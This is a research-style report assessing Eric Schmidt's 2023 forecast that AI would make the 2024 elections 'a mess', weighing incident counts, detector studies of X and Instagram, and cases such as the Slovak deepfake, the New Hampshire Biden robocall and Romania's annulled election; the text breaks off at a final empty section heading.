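# Eric Schmidt's 2023 prediction that AI would make the 2024 elections "a mess"

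## What Schmidt predicted and why

On 26 June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the American business channel CNBC that the 2024 elections were going to be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false content made with artificial intelligence. His remark became one of the standard warnings about AI and democracy ahead of 2024, when more than 60 countries held national votes.

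Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. He was then its executive chairman until 2015, when he moved to Alphabet, Google's parent company, as executive chairman and technical adviser, according to *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI* (Bonette, 2024). By 2023 he had left and was spending much of his time on philanthropy and on advising the US government about AI. He had also co-written a book, *The Age of AI*, with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computing dean at MIT. Google still owned YouTube, one of the platforms at issue.

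Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, reached the general public only in November 2022, with the release of ChatGPT. Digital Planet's *With the rise of AI, social media platforms could face perfect storm* described tools that, by the middle of 2023, could write compelling text and make realistic images, and were starting to manage video and audio. Campaigns had begun to use them. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images Will Make 2024 US Presidential Elections a ‘Mess’* (2023) gave the example of an ad from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign that June, with AI-made pictures of Donald Trump embracing and kissing Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute. Pictures like these are deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Cheap fakes, which people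 make without AI by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage, were an older problem.

The Soufan Center's *The Potential Threat Artificial Intelligence Poses to the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2023) cited an estimate from DeepMedia, a deepfake-detection company, that people were posting three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes as in 2022. These are growth rates from an unstated base, so readers can infer little from them about how many deepfakes an ordinary voter would come across.

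The stakes were higher because so many places would vote in 2024, including India, the United States and the European Union. Some counts put the number of countries holding elections that year well above 60. A Columbia University dean, opening a conference that Aspen Digital (2024) co-hosted that March, spoke of about 2 billion people in 80 countries.

### The CNBC interview

Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI* quotes Schmidt as saying on the programme *Squawk Box* that the 2024 elections "are going to be a mess" because "social media is not ..." He said the companies were working on the problem but had not solved it, and that "the trust and safety groups are getting made smaller, not larger." These teams write and enforce a platform's rules on harmful or deceptive content, and several large platforms had recently cut theirs.

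Schmidt also said that "the short-term danger is misinformation". Misinformation is any false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Much of what he had in mind was disinformation, the narrower category of false information that people spread to deceive.

CNBC then asked about YouTube, which had announced earlier that month that it would stop removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud, errors or glitches in the 2020 US election. YouTube said that removing them could "have the unintended effect of curtailing free speech". Schmidt replied that social media should allow "free speech for humans, not computers". He said platforms should mark all content, know who their users are and hold people to account if they break the law. He admitted that this would not settle disagreements about facts, but said it would at least establish that humans were making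 the claims.

Schmidt more or less sidestepped the question, since the people repeating false claims about 2020 were mostly human. But his answer does narrow the forecast to machine-made falsehoods that nobody had labelled or traced, which excludes real people repeating familiar lies under their own names. The headlines left out some of this. CNBC titled its story *'The 2024 elections are going to be a mess' because of A.I.* (2023), which makes the technology the cause, whereas Schmidt himself blamed the platforms for failing to deal with it.

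Schmidt made broader claims the same Monday at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. According to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023), he said the campaign would be "full, full of false information that anyone can generate", and that "every side, every grassroots group and every politician" would use generative AI to harm their opponents. Part of the worry was that, as Axios put it, anyone in a basement could use open models such as Meta's LLaMA to create a far-reaching fake influence campaign.

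Some reports merge the two appearances. iHLS's *Former Google CEO Warns of AI Effects on the 2024 U.S. Elections*, for instance, combines the Aspen lines with the interview and credits CNBC. But Schmidt made a different prediction at each. He forecast on CNBC that protection would fail, and at Aspen that everybody would misuse the technology. Taken literally, the Aspen prediction would be false if even one politician did not misuse it.

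### The reasoning behind it

Neither appearance gave Schmidt much room to explain his reasoning, which he had set out seven weeks earlier in an essay for *The Atlantic* with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt writes in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy* that the two met for lunch in New York in October 2022 and found that their worries fitted together. Haidt had been writing about the damage social media does to democratic institutions. Schmidt had come to think that he and others in the industry had been naive about human nature and tribalism. In his view, they had not realized how much harm a small number of trolls, foreign agents and "domestic jerks" could do once they had a megaphone, or that fights between groups would be among the best drivers of engagement.

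Haidt and Schmidt (2023), in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, set out four threats. The first and, in their view, most obvious was that AI would wash "ever-larger torrents of garbage" into public conversation. They argued that making a realistic fake no longer takes money or skill, so there would be more of them. They also drew on Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who recommended flooding the media with rubbish because propaganda can work without persuading anybody, so long as it leaves people disoriented, distrustful and angry. They expected that the more deepfakes circulated, the less people would trust anything and the freer they would be to believe what they like.

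So Haidt and Schmidt were not reassured when the public quickly dismissed the fake photos of Trump's arrest that circulated that spring. Even the harmless picture of the pope in a puffer jacket added to the volume of fake content. They also expected video with a matching voice to be far harder to disregard than a still image, much as an optical illusion still works on people who know it is one.

This argument has two weak points. The first is the step from more fakes to less trust. In support of the general worry, Haidt and Schmidt cited a review of research which found that most reported associations between digital media use and trust were bad for democracy, but those are only associations, and they predate generative AI. The second is the assumption that people will see more fakes because more exist. Some researchers disputed this at the time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How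 to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* argued that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it.

The second threat was skilful manipulation by AI "super-influencers", some of them built for a single person. Haidt and Schmidt asked readers to imagine a casino that could design a new slot machine for each customer and staff the floor with charming greeters modelled on that customer's tastes, friends and favourite actors. In this analogy, social media feeds were already the personalised slot machines. Chatbots would be the greeters, and some would pose as real people and try to sway their users' politics. Unlike the flood of garbage, this kind of manipulation needs few messages, but it works only if they persuade people.

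The other two threats have less to do with the 2024 vote. One was that AI would make social media more addictive for teenagers. The other was that it would strengthen authoritarian governments, which could use it to steer their own citizens and foreign publics.

The essay gave a deadline, which the CNBC remark did not spell out. It used the image of a malevolent deity turning up the dials on everything social media was already doing to polarisation, disinformation and mental health "within the next 18 months", in time for the presidential election. Counting from May 2023, that period runs to November 2024.

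Haidt and Schmidt proposed five reforms:

- Platforms should authenticate all users, including bots. People could keep their pseudonyms, but the platform would check that there was a person behind the account.
- Platforms or governments should require watermarks or similar marking for AI-generated images, video and audio.
- Platforms should open their data to users, officials and researchers.
- The law should make clear that platforms can sometimes be liable for what they choose to promote.
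- The age of "internet adulthood" should rise from 13 to 16, with real enforcement.

Schmidt gave CNBC a shorter version of this list as his remedy: knowing the users, marking the content, and holding somebody responsible. *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, a reply by a researcher at the Psychology of Technology Institute, accepted all four threats but considered the reforms too weak.

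### How the warning changed

Schmidt repeated the forecast often, in varying words. In May 2023 he said on the British radio station LBC that he expected fake images and videos of politicians to flood election campaigns, according to Firstpost's *No elections safe from AI*. He told TIME that the 2024 elections "globally" would be "very difficult", naming India's, and that social media companies were not ready for the deluge of fake videos, pictures and voices he expected. He called the solutions "pretty straightforward": knowing who the users are and where the content came from.

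Schmidt made the strongest version of this prediction at Harvard in October 2023, when asked about psychological warfare with AI. *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* (Martinez, 2023) quotes him as saying that the 2024 elections "are going to be an unmitigated disaster". *A tech warning* (Harvard Gazette, 2023), which covers the same evening, reports him as saying that elections in India, the US and Europe would be awash with fake material and "potentially" a disaster. In that account, he was warning that a disaster might happen rather than predicting one.

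Schmidt was somewhat hopeful that night, because he expected a market for detection tools to develop, with the "Good Guys AI" staying slightly ahead most of the time. His co-author, Huttenlocher, doubted that social media companies could label users and content even if they wanted to, because either the left or the right would decide that the labels put it at a disadvantage and go after the companies.

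By December Schmidt had turned to remedies. In *Eric Schmidt has a 6-point plan for fighting election misinformation* (2023), published in *MIT Technology Review*, he asked platforms to take six steps. They should verify that there are humans behind accounts, and record where and when each piece of content entered the network, using a time stamp and an encrypted internet address that nobody can remove. They should detect deepfakes and warn users about them, as phones flag likely spam calls, and share a list of advertisers that follow the rules. They should also equip trust and safety teams better, perhaps with trained volunteers like Wikipedia's, and pay for research. Schmidt thought these measures could "help stem the tide" before the next year's elections, though not solve the whole problem. This view was more conditional than "going to be a mess", since it implied that the outcome still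 depended on what the companies did.

Hammer (2023), in *Google's plan to quash AI-generated election misinformation*, quoted Schmidt's June remark five days after the plan came out, alongside a poll in which nearly six in ten American adults worried that AI would amplify misinformation in the presidential race.

### After the vote

Two weeks after the American election, Schmidt was at Princeton to promote a new book, *Genesis*. When a graduate student complained about what social media had done to politics, he answered that none of social media's inventors had thought "we would become a threat to democracy", according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024).

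Schmidt gave more detail in an interview with the journalist Don Lemon, released on 5 December as The Don Lemon Show's *Eric Schmidt on the Future of A.I., Journalism, & Reparations* (2024). He still listed misinformation first among the dangers, but expected most of it to come later. He said existing systems were "poorly targeted" because people made something up and spread it to everyone. New systems, he said, would tailor lies to each person's weaknesses. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that he made the same argument to NPR two months later, saying AI systems could become "the great persuaders" for a demagogue who wanted to promise everything to everyone.

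Princeton's and NPR's accounts contain no verdict on the 2023 forecast. In his answer to Lemon, Schmidt didn't mention the previous month's election, and he neither retracted the prediction nor claimed to have been right. According to the *Atlantic* essay, personalised influencers would arrive within 18 months, but 19 months later he was still describing them in the future tense. He seems to have been tacitly conceding that the timing was off, at least for the second threat.

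### What would count as being right

The CNBC sentence is hard to score because Schmidt gave no probability and no measure or threshold for "a mess." The phrase could mean a disputed count, a confused electorate or just an unpleasant campaign.

It is also unclear which countries Schmidt meant. PetaPixel took the remark to be about the American presidential election. Business Today's *Free speech for humans, not computers* (2023) also read it as American, but added that India would be voting too. The plural "elections" doesn't settle the question, because Americans often say "the 2024 elections" for the various races they hold on one day. The TIME and Harvard remarks suggest that Schmidt was thinking of several large democracies, so it seems fair to test the forecast on the United States first and then on the others.

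Schmidt's sentence contains three claims, about platforms, content and consequences, and any of them could be true even if the next were false.

Schmidt predicted that platforms would fail to protect voters. Evidence for this would include deceptive AI content that stayed up without a label, rules that companies announced but did not enforce, and further cuts to the teams responsible. Prompt removal and reliable labelling would be evidence against it. A quiet election would not be enough to refute the prediction, because platforms could have weak protections that few people exploited.

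Schmidt also predicted that false AI content would be everywhere. Testing this requires knowing what share of the content voters saw was false and made with AI. If that share was tiny, "everywhere" is wrong. Researchers often work from an incident database, a list of reported uses of AI in elections that they usually compile from news coverage. A long list from many countries would support the claim that such content spread widely, but it could not show what share of the content voters saw was fake. The count should exclude cheap fakes, which are made without AI, and openly labelled AI ads, since Schmidt's complaint was about false content. By the *Atlantic* essay's logic, though, even an obvious joke adds to the flood.

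The last claim, that the elections would be a mess as a result, is the one most people remember and the hardest to establish. A fake that changed a result, kept people from voting or set off a serious dispute over the count would clearly support it. But Haidt and Schmidt's argument did not depend on anyone being persuaded, so damage to trust counts as well. That includes the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake. This makes the forecast difficult to refute, because if no votes moved, a defender can still point to falling trust, which has many other causes. Schmidt predicted that AI would cause the mess, so an election that went badly for unrelated reasons would not support him. Evidence that few voters believed the fakes, and that trust either held up or fell for other reasons, would count against him.

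## How much AI-made content appeared in the 2024 elections

Researchers have counted AI content in the 2024 elections in two ways, so their very different totals can both be right. Some listed the cases that journalists and fact-checkers reported, and found a few hundred at most worldwide. Others ran detection software over large collections of social media posts, and found hundreds of thousands of apparently AI-made images on X alone.

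### Lists of reported cases

The magazine WIRED kept one of the best-known lists of AI-made content in the 2024 elections. It included a case only if it had been found "in the wild" and WIRED or another outlet was highly confident that it involved generative AI and not just ordinary editing, according to its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*. WIRED called the list "almost certainly an undercount". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries then on the list in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

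Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use, and in 19 of the 22 campaign cases the aim seemed to be to improve campaign material. For instance, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They also counted wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive because they sorted cases by intent, though such answers could still mislead voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception.

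For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Even the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire was a fixed recording that an impersonator could have voiced. One video on the list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

These are rough estimates by people who had predicted in 2023 that AI would not bring a wave of misinformation. They are also estimates of the cost of a single fake. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would stop most people from making fakes for fun, and it adds up quickly for anyone who wants a thousand of them. Haidt and Schmidt were worried about volume, which the estimates don't really address.

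The German Marshall Fund's list of deepfakes, *Spitting Images*, had different entry rules. It started in September 2023, left out AI-written text, and had 133 entries when Kapoor and Narayanan checked. Deepfakes were included only if they had attracted international media coverage or a fact-check, mostly in English, and a campaign of fakes with the same story counted as one entry.

The largest total, 215 incidents, comes from *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE searched media coverage of all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found at least one incident in 80% of them. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20%, and other sources 9%. The remaining 46% had no known source.

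In its press release, IPIE (2025) says it aimed to capture "all reported political uses" of generative AI, including voter targeting, so some later reports are wrong to describe all 215 incidents as deceptive deepfakes. The 69% of incidents counted as harmful are those "portrayed as having a harmful role", and IPIE's description doesn't establish how much harm they did. Reporters are also more likely to write about a fake than about a party that used AI to tidy up a leaflet. The 215 incidents in 50 countries average only about four per country, so the 80% figure shows that AI use was widespread but not that there was much of it.

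The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) puts the institute's total for the UK general election at 16, and Europarabct reports 11 for the European Parliament and French elections combined. Researchers working with DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, identified 14 cases in France alone, from 482 news articles covering roughly the first half of 2024. Their count was bound to be higher because it included parody and voter profiling. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* warns that campaigns have little incentive to reveal that they use AI, so any such list will miss cases.

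Estimates of how widespread the problem was also depend on what is counted. In May 2024 the Turing Institute reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed, or about one in six, compared with IPIE's four in five. Some of the difference is due to timing, since the tools improved and spread during 2024. But most of it is probably because IPIE counted any reported political use of AI, not just interference.

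*The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined data from two prominent trackers and sorted the cases into categories ranging from informing and campaigning to defaming and "impostering". Because the uses vary so widely, the total number of cases is a very poor measure of deception.

### AI compared with other falsehoods

The News Literacy Project, an American education group, collected viral falsehoods of every kind about the presidential race, which gives an idea of how many involved AI. Only 6% of its 941 examples used AI, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. More than twice as many, 147, were claims made with no evidence, real or faked.

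The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* reported an earlier count, in which 45 of 672 examples, or 7%, used AI. The two counts imply that only about a dozen of the 269 examples added later used AI. If anything, AI's share of the collection fell as the vote approached, whereas a late surge in AI content would have raised it.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in the same collection. They also cite an Indian fact-checker that reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and a ratio of more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. In one of the Indian cheap fakes, somebody cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

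Others who followed these elections had the same impression. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* says many of the viral items its fact-checkers handled were cheap fakes. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a British parliamentary committee that AI produced little misleading content in 2024 compared with sources such as politicians and influencers who made false statements.

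All these comparisons assume that fact-checkers can recognise AI-made content. They may well have missed AI-written text, and perhaps some very convincing images. But they would have to have missed a great deal for AI-made content to have been as common as cheap fakes.

### What detectors found on X and Instagram

Detection software avoids the main weakness of the lists because it doesn't depend on journalists noticing the content. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) analyzed 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024, along with about 2.46 million images. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated. For text, they trained a smaller model on human tweets about the 2020 election and AI-written imitations of them. The models classified 12.33% of the images and 1.37%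 of the texts as AI-made.

GPT-4o gave a usable answer for about 2.23 million of the images (90.5%). About 275,000 of these (12.33%) were AI images, all from X over three months. That is more than a thousand for every incident on IPIE's list, which covers 50 countries and a whole year.

The gap exists mainly because nobody reported most of these images as incidents, and there was usually no reason to. AI-made images are not necessarily deceptive, and Chen and colleagues did not sort theirs by whether they could fool anyone. A scan can also count the same picture every time somebody posts it, while a tracker may record a whole campaign as one entry. The lists may still have missed most of the deceptive material. If only 1% of the 275,000 images were meant to deceive, that would be 2,750, more than ten times IPIE's total.

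About one election image in eight was AI-made, but images are only a small part of what people post on X. Even if every AI image had its own post, only about 2.5% of election posts would contain an AI image or AI text, leaving aside the images that GPT-4o couldn't classify. The study did not measure views, so we can't tell from these figures what people saw.

A small group did most of the sharing. Around 10% of the users who shared AI images were responsible for 80% of them, and 3% of those who shared AI text were responsible for 80% of it. Still, 23% of the users who shared any image shared at least one made by AI. Fake news was far more concentrated in 2016, when 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of it. Among the 128 most influential spreaders of AI images, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left, and the rest had no clear affiliation. Influential spreaders were also more likely than others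 to behave like automated accounts.

The share was lower on Instagram, where *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classed 5.2% of 239,526 election images from April to early August 2024 as AI-made, or roughly 12,500. Among 139 leading accounts, the figure was 8.4%. The paper's examples include Trump on a *Back to the Future*-style film poster and Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, neither of which is likely to be mistaken for a photograph.

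Chang and colleagues also found that memes got more likes and comments than other images, whether or not they used AI, while AI images that weren't memes got fewer than average. AI memes got somewhat more engagement than other memes, but about 85% of memes used no AI. These are correlations, and popular accounts may differ in other ways. Still, they count against the assumption in Haidt and Schmidt's essay that more fakes would mean more people seeing them.

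Both studies stopped too early to show whether AI-made content surged in the last few days of the campaign. Chang and colleagues lost their data source in August, when Meta closed the tool they were using, and the X data end on 30 September, five weeks before the vote.

### How much detector errors matter

A detector can flag real images as AI-made or miss AI-made ones. When most images are real, false alarms can distort the estimate more than misses do, because there are more real images to misclassify.

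Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 2,400 images, half of them AI-made. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed AI-made images and real images wrongly flagged. A detector that mislabeled 4% of each group would score roughly the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector also misclassified 4% of the AI images and 4% of the real images in the election set. If the true share of AI images is *p*, it would flag 0.96*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) of the total. That equals 12.3% when *p* is about 9%. Out of 1,000 images, about 90 would be AI-made. The detector would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag 36 real ones, for a total of 123.

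The estimate for text is much more sensitive to detector errors. The detector's false-alarm rate on real posts must have been below 4%, because a 4% rate would have flagged 4% of posts even if nobody had used AI, and only 1.37% were flagged. But if the rate was just 1% and the detector missed 4% of AI texts, the true share would be about 0.4%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged posts would be false alarms.

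*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that a human check of 2,000 images from the X research found 6.5% false positives and 1.6% false negatives. It isn't clear what the 6.5% is a percentage of. If the detector flagged 6.5% of real images, the true share of AI images on X was only about 6%. If 6.5% of the flagged images were real, the original 12% estimate hardly changes. Anything from 6% to 12% seems defensible, and even the lower figure would mean well over 100,000 images.

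The Instagram estimate is less reliable. Research assistants checked a sample of 500 images and found the automated labels 85–92% accurate. The error rate of 8–15% is larger than the 5.2% share that Chang and colleagues estimated, so the true share could be quite a bit higher or lower.

### Volumes since 2024

Canada's April 2025 election produced better data. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues scanned X, Bluesky and Reddit from four days before the vote to the day after, and measured views on X. They classed 5.9% of election images overall, and 7.9% of those on X, as deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-made image. In tests on images from the same platforms, their detector recognised 99.2% of the real ones but only 77.9% of the fakes, so the true overall share was probably a little higher. The same correction as before gives about 6.6%.

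These images drew only 0.5% of all views on X, and the politically harmful ones drew only 0.1%. Their share of views is much closer than any 2024 count to what Schmidt's prediction was about. Realistic fabricated images were rarer, though they got more views than most of the other political categories. The Alan Turing Institute, which looked at elections throughout 2025, also saw more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk.

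The studies of the American and Canadian votes covered different countries and used different detectors and sampling methods, so their results don't establish that AI images became less common between the two votes. Livernoche and colleagues also left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

American campaigns have been using more AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the websites, emails and X posts of candidates in US elections from 2023 to 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of texts and 6.1% of images as AI-made. In races for Congress and state legislatures, the share did not rise significantly from 2023 to 2024, the year Schmidt's forecast was about, but it did from 2024 to 2025. However, only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, so the candidates in those two years are quite different. Hardly any campaigns disclosed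 their use of AI. The researchers found one website that did, and no disclosure on any of the 505 flagged X posts they checked by hand.

That study leaves out video, where the biggest change has come. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on ads known to be made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million or more by late May, about 1% of all ad spending in the 2026 races for Congress and governor. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September, and 69% of the ads carried no AI disclaimer. In mid-October, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) gave the project's count as more than 220, and Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) cited a New York Times report that put spending at $137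 million.

Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of these ads. Many place a Democratic opponent next to a polarising figure such as Hillary Clinton. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

Some of this growth is because campaigns spend more as a vote gets closer. The Wesleyan researchers only began tracking AI ads in 2026, so they have no 2024 figure to compare. They also say their totals are too low, because it is often hard to tell whether an ad used AI. But a campaign that buys airtime doesn't need its fake to go viral, which was difficult for most people making AI images in 2024. Many of these ads also ran on television, where the protections Schmidt wanted from social media companies would have made no difference.

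## Whether AI fakes changed votes or trust

The two AI fakes most often said to have threatened an election are a recording that circulated in Slovakia in September 2023 and phone calls to New Hampshire voters the following January that used a cloned Joe Biden voice. Both reached thousands of people within days of a vote, with messages that might have changed whether or how they voted, but there is no good evidence that either changed a result. Damage to trust is harder to rule out, mostly because researchers have measured it less.

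### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake video appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The video was crude, with a still picture of the pair, poor sound and subtitles.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the deepfake spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it from a hidden account to his followers on the messaging app Telegram at 12:05. Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook at about three o'clock. The police issued a warning within an hour of Marček's post, the news agency AFP published a fact-check shortly before 10 p.m., and Facebook flagged the video as false the same day. It got more than 100,000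 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Nobody could trace the video past the hidden account or say who made it. Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election in Šimečka's favour that same day, but Slovak officials could not prove a connection to the video.

Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, beat Progressive Slovakia by 23% to 18%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated flatly that the video had "swung" the vote. Exit polls that put Šimečka ahead are often cited as support for this, but exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so their figures would already include any votes the fake had changed. The polling error suggests that the pollsters missed Fico's voters, not that those voters changed their minds late. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake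 hype*, think this happened because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters.

Smer won by about 148,000 votes. Each person who switched from Šimečka to Fico would change the gap by two, so the fake would have needed to switch about 74,000 people. That is more than half of the 130,000 views, even if every view came from a different voter. The true audience was larger, because that count leaves out Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and chain emails, but persuasion on that scale is still very unlikely. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico's three-party coalition won 79 of the 150 seats and would have lost its majority with four fewer.

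Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, doubted that the fakes had worked. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said the party's own analysis suggested that it had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake audio did galvanise disenchanted voters and help Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative because the data were so limited.

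The recording also matched what many Slovaks already believed. De Nadal and Jančárik cite surveys from before the election in which only 18% trusted the government and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. The people most likely to believe the fake probably would not have voted for Šimečka anyway.

### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire case is much better documented because the man behind it, Steve Kramer, admitted responsibility. Kramer was a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the Democratic primary. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement.

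The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote a script telling Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", and a street magician turned it into a fake recording of Biden for $150. Kramer made the calls appear to come from a local Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

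The company that placed the calls reported 9,581 of them, all on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the primary. Many accounts say up to 25,000, which is roughly the number Kramer ordered. The first confused recipient rang the local Democrat at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were due to start. By Monday morning the state attorney general's office knew about the calls and the press was covering them. The magician revealed who had paid for the recording a month later.

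Biden, who was not on the ballot, won through write-ins, beating Phillips by 79,100 votes to 24,377, a margin of 54,723. If one call in ten had kept a Biden supporter at home, he would have lost 958 votes, less than 2% of that margin. Even if all 25,000 calls had gone out and each had kept a Biden supporter at home, the lost votes would have been less than half the margin. No delegates were at stake, because the national party had not approved the primary.

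In a closer race, 958 votes could decide the outcome. Maggie Hassan won New Hampshire's 2016 Senate election by 1,017. But one in ten is an assumption, and probably much too high given how quickly the news got out. At one in a hundred, Biden would have lost 96 votes because of the calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In the criminal case, Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He told jurors that he meant the calls as a warning about AI, and in June 2025 they acquitted him on all counts, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Five months later a federal court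 ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, and he said he would not, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

The case is a good warning about cheap voice cloning, but it doesn't fit Schmidt's explanation very well, because the fake was spread by telephone, where social media companies had no chance to stop it.

### Fakes that campaigns made openly

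Some of the best-known uses of AI in 2024 were not meant to fool anyone. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with an AI-generated, chubby-cheeked cartoon of himself and won the presidency that February with more than 58% of the vote. The cartoon may have softened his image among younger voters. But he had also picked the son of the popular outgoing president as his running mate, and it is impossible to tell from the result which mattered more.

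Pakistan's former prime minister, Imran Khan, was in prison, so his party used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. Candidates the party backed won more seats than any other group. The clone let Khan reach voters despite the authorities' efforts to stop him, which is close to the opposite of what Schmidt feared.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, among them fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

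| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate approved, such as speeches dubbed into other languages |
| Unflattering | "Deep roasts", such as rivals' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to add controversial statements |

Most people had been worrying only about the last of these, and the interviewees saw relatively few examples of it. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose, because they feared defamation cases and losing reputations they had spent years building. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said of one image that "we purposefully made it more cartoony", and that people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real.

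These interviews probably understate deception. A consultant who makes illegal fakes has good reason not to tell researchers, and the Taiwanese interviewees fight propaganda rather than make it. Still, the creators' explanation is plausible and suggests that an image can persuade people without deceiving them.

In Taiwan, the bigger worry was repetition. Propagandists used to paste the same message into many accounts, which made it easy to spot. With AI they can reword every copy, so one message looks like the opinion of many people. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that varied captions from ChatGPT helped paid posts avoid detection. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the effect to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic, because it crowds out real debate. This is much closer to Haidt and Schmidt's "torrents of garbage" than the famous deepfakes.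 The interviews show that people used the technique, but not that it changed public opinion.

### Romania's annulled election

Of the 2024 elections, Romania's presidential election came closest to being a mess. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been polling in single figures, won the first round on 24 November. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, and Romania voted again in May 2025.

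AI seems to have played little part in this. Intelligence reports that the president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, undeclared payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu, and tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election systems. The court did object to undeclared funding and to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, but neither its ruling nor the reports attributed Georgescu's rise to a deepfake.

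Romania's election therefore fits only part of the prediction. It was a mess and social media was central to it, but the main problems were coordinated accounts and hidden money, both of which are older than generative AI. The published documents don't establish whether AI helped to run the accounts or write their comments.

### Why many researchers expected small effects

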